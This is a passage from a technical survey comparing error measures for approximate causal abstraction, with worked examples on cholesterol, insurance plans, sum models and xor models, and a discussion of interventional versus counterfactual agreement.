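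Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can get an intervention badly wrong even when the average divergence is low. They prove that the probability of drawing an intervention with a divergence of at least ε is at most the average cross-entropy divided by ε. With a cross-entropy of 1,990, this bound exceeds 1 for any ε below 1,990, so it is uninformative there. The same argument would give a tighter bound using the average KL divergence, but calculating it would require the simulator's entropy.

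### When one model rules out an outcome

When the low-level distribution is the first argument, the divergence is infinite if the high-level model assigns zero probability to an outcome that the low-level model allows. It can remain finite if the high-level model instead assigns probability to outcomes that the low-level model rules out. For example, if the high-level model assigns half its probability to such outcomes and distributes the rest in the correct proportions, the divergence is 1 bit.

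An expected KL divergence is infinite if any term with positive weight is infinite. It can therefore exceed a worst-case Jensen–Shannon distance, which is at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. In the spoiled sum model, the high-level model assigns probability 1 to Y = S, so the expected KL divergence is infinite whenever (1, 3) has positive weight.

The high-level model can avoid this by hedging. Suppose it reserves a small probability for Y ≠ S and divides it evenly among the other seven values. With equal weights on the 16 settings of the pair, the average divergence is:

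| Probability reserved for Y ≠ S | Average KL divergence, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 1% | 0.60 |
| 6.25% | 0.51 |

The best value, 6.25%, equals the fraction of settings in which Y = S fails (1 in 16). The measure thus favours a high-level model whose error probability matches its actual error rate. With the distributions in the opposite order, the divergence would be infinite if the high-level model spread probability over more than one value of Y, because the low-level model gives probability zero to all values but one.

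KL divergence does not solve the problem of trivial abstractions either. *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Zhu et al., 2024) combines a consistency loss based on KL divergence with a projection loss, which favours the abstraction that captures most of the variation in the low-level variables. It compares the projection loss to principal component analysis. The abstract does not specify the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. According to *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Zhu et al.'s models are linear and their interventions are shifts. If the noise is also Gaussian and no variable is constant, the divergence is finite in either order.

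*On the Interventional Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2023) also extends KL divergence to interventions, but uses it to measure how close an estimated causal model is to the true one, not to compare a detailed model with a simpler one.

### Changing the background conditions

The distributional measures so far fix how likely each context is. Felekis and colleagues allow this to change. Each level has its own environment (a distribution over contexts), and the robust error they minimise is

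max over (P, Q) of average over i of D( τ(L(i; P)), H(ω(i); Q) )

where P is a low-level environment and Q a high-level one. P may be any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε_L of the observed low-level environment, and Q any within ε_H of the observed high-level one. (This is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances and then takes the square root.)

P and Q vary independently, so the worst case can move them in opposite directions. Suppose both models consist of a single variable, equal to its background input, and τ is the identity map. The abstraction is exact, but if both radii are 0.1, P can shift up by 0.1 while Q shifts down by 0.1, and the Wasserstein error is 0.2. The robust error can therefore be positive even when the abstraction is exact. Felekis and colleagues say that a very large radius approximates Beckers and Halpern's requirement that an abstraction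 hold for every low-level distribution. But that requirement lets the high-level distribution be chosen to suit each low-level one, whereas the robust error takes the worst case over both.

To guide the choice of radii, Felekis and colleagues prove that if extreme values are rare enough, the true environments lie within a certain distance of the observed ones with high probability. With many variables, this distance shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. For six variables, halving it takes 64 times as much data.

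They also prove a bound on the worst case when τ is linear. They pair up samples from the two levels and use the mean squared difference as the error. Per sample, the bound is

worst-case error ≤ average over i of ( m_i + ε_L · k + ε_H )²

Here m_i is the root-mean-square difference under intervention i in the observed environments, and k is the largest factor by which τ stretches a vector. For the sum map, k is √2. If the abstraction fits perfectly in the observed environments, with ε_L = 0.1 and ε_H = 0, the bound is 0.02.

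This guarantee is too strong when background conditions change. The general proof adds each shift directly to the final values of the variables, but a changed background input also affects everything downstream. Suppose X equals its background input and Y is 10X plus noise, with the same model at both levels. If the low-level input to X rises by 0.1, Y rises by 1. The mean squared error is then 1.01, while the formula allows 0.01. Felekis and colleagues also have a version for linear models that includes the effect of each input on every variable, and a correct bound for that version must also account for how much the model amplifies the shifts.

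Optimising for changed environments can still greatly reduce error. In one test, Felekis and colleagues used 64 features of coloured digit images as the high-level variables and added noise to all the test data. A map fitted with both radii at zero had an average error of 22,201. The error was 215 with the low-level radius their theory recommends, 61.69, and 48 with a radius of 20. On battery manufacturing data, the corresponding errors were 320, 297 and 268, with standard deviations of 140 or more, so the advantage there is uncertain. All these errors are averages over the test conditions, so they do not test the worst-case guarantee.

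### An average distance between states

The 2026 paper *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* evaluates abstractions without a divergence between distributions. Its error is

average over i and u of D( τ(L(i, u)), H(ω(i), u) )

where L(i, u) and H(ω(i), u) are again single states. Both models share the same contexts, so there is no context map to choose, and the user chooses the distance D and the probability of each intervention. It is close to the expected distance of Beckers and colleagues, with an average over interventions in place of the maximum.

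On the interventions that have positive weight, zero error is a stricter condition than the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues, although the paper states that zero error recovers it. For example, the two models that use one coin in opposite ways are exact transformations of each other, yet the average distance between them is the maximum possible.

The paper uses KL divergence in training. The method maximises the likelihood of the low-level data under the learned model, which amounts to minimising a KL divergence from the data to that model. This divergence compares distributions over low-level variables, before they are mapped to high-level ones. If the learned mechanisms are Lipschitz, the average distance between high-level states is at most a linear function of this training objective.

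## Which interventions should be tested, and how much should each count?

Different ways of bringing a person's total cholesterol to the same level can have opposite effects on the heart. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its model, HDL and LDL are each low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. The paper calls an intervention like "set total cholesterol to medium" ambiguous because it does not specify the values of the variables that affect the heart.

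Spirtes and Scheines list four ways to answer what this intervention does. One can give the whole range, 0.1 or 0.8, put probabilities on the mixes of HDL and LDL, reply "can't tell", or give a single figure such as 0.1, which they consider misleading. A randomised trial produces the last kind of answer, because its results don't show that they depend on the diets or drugs it used. The options for an error measure are much the same: take the worst implementation, average over implementations, leave the intervention out, or test only one way of carrying it out.

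### What the choice does to the error

In the same model, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently, so 73% of people with medium total cholesterol have high LDL. The overall risk in this group is 0.61. Suppose three high-level models predict the risk when total cholesterol is medium. The first predicts the observed risk of 0.61, the second predicts 0.45, which is halfway between the two true risks, and the third predicts 0.80. The error below is the difference between the predicted and actual probability of heart disease, which is the total variation distance.

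| How the mixes count | Predicts 0.45 | Predicts 0.61 | Predicts 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mixes allowed, worst one counts | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Only the high-LDL mix allowed | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Errors averaged, weights 73% and 27% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Errors averaged, equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Outcomes averaged before comparing, weights 73% and 27% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.19 |
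| Outcomes averaged before comparing, equal weights | 0 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

Each of the three models is the best in some row. The model that predicts 0.61 has no error in one row and an error of 0.51 in another, because its prediction is correct for the group but not for either mix.

The ambiguity disappears if the mix makes no difference. Spirtes and Scheines change the risks so that medium total cholesterol gives a risk of 0.3 whatever the mix, and a prediction of 0.3 then has no error in any row. But in their model HDL also causes another illness, which affects 20% of people with low HDL and 90% of those with high HDL. If the high-level model includes that illness, "set total cholesterol to medium" is ambiguous for it, though still not for the first outcome.

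Ignoring the possibility that interventions are ambiguous leads to false conclusions. A search algorithm that assumes unambiguous interventions infers from the data that total cholesterol has no effect on this other illness, although raising it through HDL does have an effect. Without that assumption, the algorithm returns "can't tell". For the original risks, dropping the assumption reduces the number of definite answers about which variable affects which from six out of twelve to two.

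### Leaving interventions out

Rubenstein and colleagues deal with the problem by restricting which interventions are allowed. They stress that their examples of exact transformations would stop being exact if more interventions were allowed. In one example, a group of causes acts linearly on a group of effects, and the high-level model keeps only the average of each group. The modeller may set a whole group but never part of one. Every cause must also have the same total effect on the group of effects, so that the average effect depends only on the average of the causes. HDL and LDL violate this second condition, so a model that uses only total cholesterol would still not be exact if the two could only be set jointly.

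There are good reasons to exclude some interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with two light bulbs and a window, where nobody can reach the switch and there are no curtains. Removing bulbs is the only available intervention, so it is the only one in the set. Beckers and colleagues doubt that it makes sense, under the ideal gas law, to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

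Dropping an intervention because the model is wrong about it is a different matter. The spoiled sum model, in which Y jumps to 7 when X1 is 1 and X2 is 3, becomes exact if we remove two of its 153 interventions, and one of those two is the empty intervention, which sets no variables.

A modeller also cannot always list every implementation. Rischel and Weichwald point out that one could "set" a thermometer reading by holding a lighter next to it or by taping the needle in place, and a model of the air in the room has no variable for the tape. They therefore want modellers to specify how they carry out each intervention. As they note, the error for total cholesterol depends on which diets the modeller permits, so a published error means little without the list of diets.

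### Where could the weights come from?

The worst case needs no weights, so it is the natural choice for someone who cannot control or observe the implementation. However, a single highly unusual implementation, such as the superheated corner of the room, can determine the score.

The average under equal weights depends on how finely the low-level model divides its variables. Suppose someone splits "high LDL" into "high" and "very high", both with a risk of 0.8 and both giving medium total cholesterol when HDL is low. There are now three mixes instead of two, so the average risk rises from 0.45 to 0.57, although nothing about cholesterol has changed.

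Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, take the weights from how often each low-level value occurs naturally. In their example, two insurance companies sell three plans:

| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a claim succeeds | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of sales, company A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of sales, company B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

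The high-level model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. This breaks the abstract invariance condition, under which two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same effects downstream. The chance of a successful claim if we give a customer a cheap plan therefore depends on which cheap plan we give them.

They reject the smallest and largest possible values as arbitrary and extreme. Using whichever cheap plan the customer would have bought anyway is more appealing, but it gives no guidance for customers who would have bought plan 3. It also depends on something nobody can usually observe after an intervention, which creates hidden common causes in the high-level model. A fixed 50:50 split ignores that one plan may be far more common than the other. The overall sales shares are generally better, but here they also come to 50:50 if the companies are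 equally large, and they give the same split for both companies.

They weight each low-level value by its probability given the variable's direct causes, here the company. (Hidden common causes require a further refinement.) At company A, plan 1 makes up 80% of cheap plans, so the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company B it is 0.26.

The company now affects the claim even after we fix the plan as cheap, so the high-level graph needs an arrow from company to claim that the low-level graph lacks. Xia and Bareinboim tested the need for such arrows on coloured images of digits, which the high-level model reduced to "light" or "dark". A neural model without the extra arrow could not learn the correct answer. With the arrow, the error fell as the data increased and was lower than that of a model trained on the full images.

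This method builds a high-level model and does not measure error. The model provably agrees with the low-level one on every interventional and counterfactual question, provided that each high-level intervention is interpreted as the weighted mixture. It does much worse if each plan is scored separately. Its prediction of 0.74 for company A is off by 0.16 for plan 1 and by 0.64 for plan 2, which averages to 0.26 under its own weights. Pooling the outcomes first also gives an error if the weights differ from the model's. For example, an intervention kernel that splits "cheap" 50:50 regardless of the company gives a total variation distance of 0.24.

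Natural frequencies are a sensible default when the intervention resembles what happens anyway. They are a poor guide to a drug that raises only HDL, because the drug's effects do not depend on the 73% and 27% in the population. The rule is also undefined when the high-level value never occurs naturally. For example, if company B sold no cheap plans, there would be no proportions to use for its customers.

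Interchange interventions also use natural frequencies, without anyone having to specify them. For example, an intervention might copy the HDL and LDL levels of a randomly chosen donor into another person. Among donors with medium total cholesterol, 73% have high LDL. However, the donor is chosen independently of the recipient, so the same procedure in the insurance example would split cheap plans 50:50 at both companies.

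Choosing donors at random also weights each high-level intervention by how common its value is. Only 8% of people have high total cholesterol, while 48% have low and 44% have medium. A model that is always wrong about "set total cholesterol to high", and right otherwise, would still agree in 92% of the tests. A doctor interested in patients with high cholesterol would want different weights.

### Interventions that change a mechanism

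All the cholesterol interventions above set a variable to a fixed value. Many real interventions instead modify the value it would otherwise have, such as by halving a patient's LDL level. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends the exact theory to these cases. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another function, which can be non-constant but cannot depend on any new causes. An ordinary, "hard" intervention is the special case where the function is constant. The pushes in the spring simulation of Kekić and colleagues are soft interventions.

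An intervention can be soft at one level and hard at the other. In an example by Massidda and colleagues, the low-level model multiplies two whole numbers, and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. Doubling one of the numbers is a soft intervention because it does not fix the number's value. But the result is always even, so the high-level counterpart is the hard intervention "set this number to even".

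Soft interventions can also cover cases that the rule for ω leaves out. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), a short survey, mentions interventions that affect only some of the variables in a group. Setting X1 to 1 in the sum model is an example. It has no hard counterpart, but a soft intervention can serve as its counterpart by making S a function of the high-level background input that takes the values 1 to 4.

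Once the intervention has a counterpart, its error can be computed. The context map still adds U1 and U2, which sum to 3 in four contexts. S ends up as 1, 2, 3 and 4 in these contexts, but the high-level background input is 3 in all of them, so the function gives the same value each time. That value is off by at least 2 in one of the four contexts, and so is Y. If distance is the difference in S plus the difference in Y, the error is 4, even though the model is exact on all 153 of its hard interventions.

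Massidda and colleagues do not address approximate error, but one of their results bears on it. Two high-level soft interventions may agree in every state the model reaches and differ only in states it never reaches. Comparing outcomes context by context cannot distinguish them, so ω is no longer unique. For example, suppose two numbers are never both odd, and a soft intervention sets a third number to their sum. If the high-level model tracks only whether each number is odd or even, the intervention could be described as "the third is even exactly when the first two are both even or both odd" or as "the third is even exactly when the first two are both even". The rules differ only when the first two numbers are both odd, and there the first rule is correct. To make ω unique, the paper's stricter definition also requires consistency for settings of the model's variables that no context produces.

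### Should tests include states that no input produces?

Interchange interventions use only values from real inputs. One reason to accept this restriction is that an error on an unnatural value may be irrelevant to how a network handles any question it will receive.

But a causal model is supposed to predict the effects of changes, including new ones. Spirtes and Scheines explicitly assume that one can set variables to values with zero probability in the population. Suppose that high HDL with low LDL never occurred naturally. Tests with natural values would then use only the high-LDL mix for medium total cholesterol, and the model that predicts 0.80 would show no error. The first drug to raise HDL alone would produce a risk of 0.1 instead of the predicted 0.80. The same problem arises with mechanisms, since only a test with two odd numbers could distinguish the two rules for odd and even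 numbers.

The right choice of interventions depends on what the high-level model is for. If it describes how a network answers ordinary questions, natural values are enough, and errors elsewhere should not count against it. If someone plans to edit the network's internal states, the tests should include the values those edits will produce. When both uses matter, two scores are more informative than one average, because many easy natural cases can hide failures on the edited values.

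### One variable at a time or several?

Beckers and colleagues want to test joint interventions because variables sometimes act together, as in their example of two coins whose effect shows only when both are set. Rubenstein and colleagues give another reason. In one of their examples, X1 is always 1 and the high-level variable is the sum of X1 and X2. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, so it can count as "set the sum to 1", and setting both to 0 counts as "set the sum to 0". All the distributions match. But someone who has already set X2 to 0 only needs to set X1 as well, while in the high-level model they must undo "set the sum to 1" before they can set the sum to 0. This conflict would not appear if only single-variable interventions were tested.

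Single-variable tests also have advantages. A failure points to one variable, and the test is less likely to create a combination of values that no input produces. There are also far fewer tests to run. Ten variables with two values each allow 20 single-variable interventions and 59,028 joint ones.

Joint interventions can also make an average error misleadingly low, because the more variables an intervention sets, the fewer it leaves to predict. Of the 153 interventions in the sum model that have a counterpart, 136 set Y, so they cannot be used to detect an error in the equation for Y. If we replace the high-level equation with "Y is always 7", which is wrong whenever Y is not set by intervention, the two models still agree on those 136. With equal weights and a distance of 1 for any mismatch, the average error is only 0.11. The worst-case distance is unaffected, because agreement on some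 interventions does not lower a maximum. IIA avoids the problem by comparing an output that the swaps never set directly, and the pairwise measures avoid it by observing only variables outside the set they intervene on. For other averages, the simplest fix is to give no weight to interventions that leave nothing to predict.

### The measures side by side

In the table, "worst" means that only the largest error counts. Where the user chooses one distribution over low-level interventions, that distribution determines the weights in both middle columns.

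| Measure | Interventions tested | Weights over implementations | Weights over high-level interventions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case distance | allowed ones with a counterpart | worst | worst | user's metric on states, in the worst context |
| Expected distance | allowed ones with a counterpart | worst | worst | user's metric, averaged over contexts |
| Probability of a serious error | allowed ones with a counterpart | worst | worst | probability that the user's metric reaches β |
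| Distance with an intervention distribution | allowed ones with a counterpart | user's choice, all above zero | worst | user's metric, averaged over contexts |
| α-on-average abstraction | all with a counterpart | equal | proportional to the number of implementations | user's metric on states |
| IIA | swaps between real inputs | frequency among source inputs | frequency among source inputs | whether the outputs match |
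| Category-theoretic error | every setting of every subset of high-level variables | intervention kernel | worst | Jensen–Shannon, all high-level variables together |
| IC and IIL | every low-level setting of the chosen groups | worst | worst | Jensen–Shannon on the observed variables, at the high level (IC) or low level (IIL) |
| ISIL and ISC | every high-level setting of the chosen variables | equal | worst | Jensen–Shannon on the observed variables, at the high level (ISIL) or low level (ISC) |
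| Average KL divergence | user's choice, including soft interventions | user's choice | user's choice | KL, with the low-level distribution first |
| Robust error of Felekis and colleagues | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | user's distance between distributions, in the worst pair of environments |
| Average distance in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* | user's choice | user's choice | user's choice | user's distance on states, averaged over contexts |

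## Can the measures disagree about the same pair of models?

They can, to the point of putting the same models in opposite orders. Take the low-level sum model, for which Y = S is exact, and pair it with three faulty high-level models instead:

- **Model A:** Y = S + 1.
- **Model B:** Y = S, except that Y = 0 when S = 6.
- **Model C:** Y = 6 − S.

A is always slightly wrong. B is right except in one case, where it is badly wrong. C reverses the effect of S. In the table, errors in Y are absolute differences, and the Jensen–Shannon distances use base-2 logarithms.

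| Score | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst error in Y | 1 | 6 | 6 | A |
| Mean error over the 16 joint settings of X1 and X2 | 1 | 0.375 | 2.5 | B |
| Mean error over the 7 values of S | 1 | 0.857 | 3.43 | B |
| IIA, swapping X1 and X2 together | 0% | 93.75% | 25% | B |
| Worst Jensen–Shannon distance under interventions on S | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| No intervention: Jensen–Shannon distance on Y alone | 0.306 | 0.197 | 0 | C |
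| No intervention: Jensen–Shannon distance on S and Y jointly | 1 | 0.25 | 0.866 | B |
| No intervention: Wasserstein distance on Y alone | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | C |

Each model comes first in at least one row.

### What causes each reversal

The ranking of A and B depends on how the errors are aggregated. B's only mistake is an error of 6 at S = 6, so its worst error is 6 and its mean error is 6 times the weight of that case. A's mean error is 1 whatever the weights, so B has the lower mean when S = 6 has a weight below 1/6. That weight is 1/16 if the 16 joint settings are weighted equally, and 1/7, just under the threshold, if the seven sums are. A user who sets both inputs to their maximum a quarter of the time should prefer A, because B's mean error is then 1.5. The expected distance of Beckers and colleagues gives the same 1, 6 and 6 as the top row, because it averages over contexts but takes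 the worst intervention.

Mean squared error also ranks A ahead of B. Over the 16 joint settings, it is 1, 2.25 and 10 for the three models. Average KL divergence gives the same ranking if Y has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 at both levels, because each divergence is then half the squared error. The averages are 0.5, 1.125 and 5, using natural logarithms. Without noise, the average KL divergence is infinite for all three models.

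The ranking of A and C depends on the measure because some measures count mistakes and others measure their size. A's prediction is never exactly right, so its IIA is 0%. C is right when S = 3, which happens in 4 of the 16 joint settings, so its IIA is 25%. But C is off by 2.5 on average, and A by only 1. A also predicts every change in Y correctly, because raising S by 2 raises Y by 2 in both A and the low-level model. C gets the sign of every such change wrong. IIA therefore ranks C above A, even though A is better for predicting what an intervention will change.

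The three models tie in the fifth row only because the measure takes a maximum and uses a distance that ignores the size of errors. When S is set, each route leads to a single value of Y, so any mismatch gives a distance of 1. Each model has a mismatch for at least one value of S, so its maximum is 1. Averaging over the 16 joint settings instead would give 1, 0.0625 and 0.75, and the models would no longer tie.

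C ranks first alone only when there are no interventions and the comparison covers only Y. The distribution of S is symmetric around 3, so 6 − S has the same distribution as S, and C predicts the distribution of Y perfectly. Comparing S and Y together reveals C's error, since the low-level model produces (S, Y) pairs like (0, 0) and C produces pairs like (0, 6). This joint comparison contains the same information as IIA because no outside factor affects both S and Y here, so Y is the same whether S takes its value naturally or by intervention. The squared distance equals the share of swaps that fail (1, 0.0625 and 0.75).

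No single row is the correct one, but the two rows that rank C first are poorly suited to causal purposes because they test a model of how S affects Y without changing or observing S.

The scores also depend on the abstraction map. C becomes exact if S stands for 6 − X1 − X2 instead of the sum, and A becomes exact if the map adds 1 to the low-level Y (and sends 7 to 0). No relabelling of S and Y can make B exact, because B gives the same Y for two values of S, while the low-level model gives a different Y for each of the seven sums. Ranking by average error is misleading here too, since it puts B first.

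### How far apart can the distances be on one intervention?

Part of the disagreement in the table comes from the choice of distance, and simple inequalities bound that part. For a fixed intervention, let P be the low-level distribution mapped to the high level, Q the distribution the high-level model predicts, and T the total variation distance between them.

Suppose somebody draws outcomes in pairs, so that the first outcome in each pair follows P and the second follows Q. The two may depend on each other in any way. For any event E,

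P(E) − Q(E) ≤ Pr(first outcome in E, second not in E) ≤ Pr(outcomes differ).

The left-hand side can be as large as T, so the chance that matched outcomes differ is at least T. The best matching reaches T by pairing equal outcomes wherever P and Q overlap. Running both models in the same context also matches outcomes, but often badly. For model C without intervention, T is 0 for Y alone, but the two values of Y differ in three quarters of the contexts.

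The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is the square of the distance. In bits, it satisfies

T²/(2 ln 2) ≤ JSD ≤ T.

The upper bound follows from the recognition game of Rischel and Weichwald, in which player B sees an outcome and guesses whether it came from P or Q. B's best possible average score is JSD. P and Q share a common part with total probability 1 − T. Suppose B also learns whether the outcome came from this part. If it did, B can't tell which distribution produced it and scores 0. Otherwise, B scores at most 1. The second case has probability T, so B's average is at most T. B can't do better without the extra information, so JSD is also at most T.

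The lower bound comes from comparing P and Q with their even mixture. Each is at a total variation distance of T/2 from the mixture. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in natural logarithms is at least twice the squared total variation distance, so both divergences from the mixture are at least T²/2, and so is their average. Dividing by ln 2 converts this bound to bits.

These bounds are old; *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) calls the bound by total variation classical. Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures*, gives the exact minimum for each T. In bits it is 1 − h((1 − T)/2), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Two outcomes with probabilities (1 − T)/2 and (1 + T)/2 in one distribution, and the reverse in the other, reach this minimum. The simpler quadratic bound is close to it for small T but gives only 0.72 at T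 = 1, where the true minimum is 1. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) proves both a lower and an upper bound for a wider family of divergences. (Its definition of total variation contains a stray factor of one half, which its own stated range of 0 to 2 contradicts.)

In terms of the distance itself, a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.1 means that T lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.12. That is a wide range, and it leaves room for reversals:

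| P | Q | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| (0.375, 0.625, 0) | (0.625, 0.375, 0) | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The top pair has less misplaced probability than the bottom pair but a larger Jensen–Shannon distance. In the top pair, some outcomes are possible under only one distribution, so player B can tell for certain which distribution produced them. In the bottom pair, every outcome that occurs is possible under both distributions, so player B can never be certain.

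The total variation distance T also constrains the other two distances. When outcomes are whole numbers from 0 to 7, any misplaced probability must move at least 1 and at most 7, so the Wasserstein distance lies between T and 7T. KL divergence is at least 2T²/ln 2 bits and has no upper limit.

All four distances are therefore zero for the same pairs of distributions, so switching between them cannot change whether a measure is zero. If one measure gives zero and another does not, they must test different interventions, give some interventions no weight, use different variables, or match contexts differently.

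### Why the expected distance is at least the Wasserstein distance

The matching argument also proves that the expected distance of Beckers and colleagues can never be smaller than the Wasserstein distance.

Choose a context map that carries the low-level probabilities onto the high-level ones, and fix an intervention i. Draw a low-level context at random and run both models, each in its own matching context. The result is a matched pair of outcomes, one following P and the other Q. The expected distance for i is the average distance within such pairs, so it cannot be below the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average that any matching can achieve. This holds for every intervention and every context map, and therefore

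expected distance ≥ largest Wasserstein distance over the allowed interventions.

The two sides can differ partly because a context map sends each low-level context to exactly one high-level context, while the Wasserstein distance can split an outcome's probability among several others. The requirement to use one map for every intervention has more interesting consequences.

### Two models with the same interventional distributions

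Proposition 4.5 of Beckers and colleagues states that the expected distance is zero if and only if the abstraction is exact, in the probabilistic sense of equal distributions under every allowed intervention. They call the result straightforward and give no proof. A pair of models with four fair, independent bits U1, U2, V1 and V2 as background inputs is a counterexample:

- **Low level:** X = U1, and Y = X xor U2. (The xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal.)
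- **High level:** X = V1, and Y = V2.

The abstraction map is the identity, and all nine interventions on X and Y are allowed. Without intervention, both models make all four combinations of X and Y equally likely. Setting X to 0 or 1 leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both models, and the same holds for X when Y is set. Setting both variables fixes the outcome. The models therefore have the same distribution under every intervention, so the abstraction is exact by the probabilistic definition.

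We can also compare the models one context at a time. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 always flips Y in the low-level model but never changes it in the high-level model. So in every context, whatever the context map, the high-level prediction of Y is wrong under exactly one of these two interventions. The average errors under "set X to 0" and "set X to 1" therefore add up to 1, and the larger is at least 1/2.

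A suitable context map achieves 1/2. Let the distance be the sum of the absolute differences in X and Y, and let V1 = U1. Two possible choices for V2 give these average distances:

| Intervention | V2 = U2 | V2 = U1 xor U2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| set X to 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| set X to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| set Y, or set both | 0 | 0 |
| worst | 1 | 1/2 |

Each intervention has a context map that brings the distance to zero, but no single map does so for all interventions. The largest Wasserstein distance is 0, while the expected distance is 1/2.

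The proposition holds in one direction. If the expected distance is zero, then every Wasserstein distance is zero by the inequality above, so all the distributions agree. The converse fails for the bits, and it can also fail in another way. Suppose Y is always 0 in both models, the low-level model has two equally likely contexts, and the high-level model has two contexts with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The distributions agree because Y is constant, but no context map carries one set of probabilities onto the other, so the expected distance is undefined.

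One natural repair is to keep the distance and strengthen the definition of exactness, so that it requires a single context map under which the two routes agree in every context that can occur. Another is to keep the definition and replace the distance with the largest Wasserstein distance, which is zero exactly when all the distributions agree. The choice depends on what the high-level model is supposed to represent correctly.

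### Counterfactual and interventional agreement

The two models in the example differ on counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same context under a different intervention. For example, suppose X was 0 and Y was 1. If X had been 1 instead, Y would always have been different in the low-level model but never in the high-level model. An interventional question concerns only how Y is distributed when X is set, and that distribution is the same in both models.

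Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) describe a family of such models in *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem*. One binary variable can respond to another in four ways: it can always be 0, always be 1, copy the other, or do the opposite. When the response is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both interventions, the family has one free parameter, λ, between 0 and 1/2. Each constant response has probability λ, and copying and opposing each have probability 1/2 − λ. Every value of λ gives the same interventional distributions, but the probability that a change in the cause would have flipped the effect is 1 − 2λ. The low-level model above has λ = 0, and the high-level model has λ = 1/2.

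The expected distance detects differences in λ. In any context where one model predicts that Y would flip and the other predicts that it would not, at least one of the two predictions of Y is wrong. The expected distance between two members of the family is therefore at least half the difference between their flip probabilities. For the pair above, the flip probabilities are 1 and 0, which again gives 1/2.

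The same thing happens with continuous variables. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial in which a dose t between 0 and 10 gives an average health score of 10 sin(πt/14), plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The first model adds each patient's noise term at every dose. The second adds it at doses below 5 and subtracts it at doses above 5. The noise is symmetric, so the two models predict the same distribution of health at every dose. But suppose Alice received a dose of 4 and scored 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. With a dose of 6, she would have scored 6.9 according to the first model and 12.6 according to the second. If the expected distance is extended to continuous variables, it is at least 0.80, the average size of the noise, for this pair.

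The measures in this field fall on both sides of the line. For the pair of xor models, their scores are:

| Measure | Score for the xor pair |
|---|---|
| Category-theoretic error | 0 |
| Pairwise consistency error (IC) | 0 |
| Average KL divergence | 0 |
| Expected distance | 1/2 |
| Worst-case distance | 1 |
| IIA, swapping X | 50% |

(For IIA, the inputs are U1 and U2, the output is Y, and the high-level model receives V1 = U1 and V2 = U1 xor U2, so that it gives the right answer on every ordinary input. A swap leads to agreement only if base and source have the same U1.)

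Measures that give a score of 0 use only distributions. Rischel and Weichwald deliberately represent models by kernels instead of equations because they do not consider counterfactuals. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (2024) likewise assesses consistency only for observations and interventions. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) defines consistency separately for each quantity of interest, including counterfactual ones, so a modeller can require as much agreement as the application needs. The distinction between interventional and counterfactual agreement is well established outside the study of abstraction. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) defines the two kinds of equivalence separately and notes that models with the same causal mechanism can be interventionally equivalent without being counterfactually equivalent.

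Disagreements that appear in no interventional distribution may be untestable, which is one argument against counting them in an error measure. Nobody can give Alice both doses under identical circumstances, and De Lara calls the choice between models that differ only in this way arbitrary and unfalsifiable. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that causal analysis should do without counterfactuals for this reason. On that view, the distance of 1/2 in the xor example reflects how somebody chose to write the equations, not anything about the system.

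That does not always hold. Gresele and colleagues show that measuring more variables can rule out some counterfactual models. In the xor example, suppose U2 is a gene that a laboratory can measure. Experiments on X within each genetic group would show that Y depends on X in both groups, in opposite directions, which would refute the high-level claim that X never affects Y.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to neural networks, because a researcher can run a network on an input, change an internal value, and run it again on the same input. Geiger and colleagues therefore speak of a network's counterfactual behaviour and test it directly, one base input at a time. If the high-level model is meant to explain how the network handles individual inputs, a measure that pools all inputs before comparing the models can miss real errors, as it does for the xor pair.

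In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a position between Dawid's and Pearl's. Pearl's theory obtains counterfactuals by adding unobserved background variables until a model is deterministic. Beckers accepts this when those variables stand for real properties of the world, but he argues that sometimes no such properties exist, even in simple settings. For models that already include every real cause, he instead proposes that the outcomes a variable would have under different settings of its causes are independent of each other.

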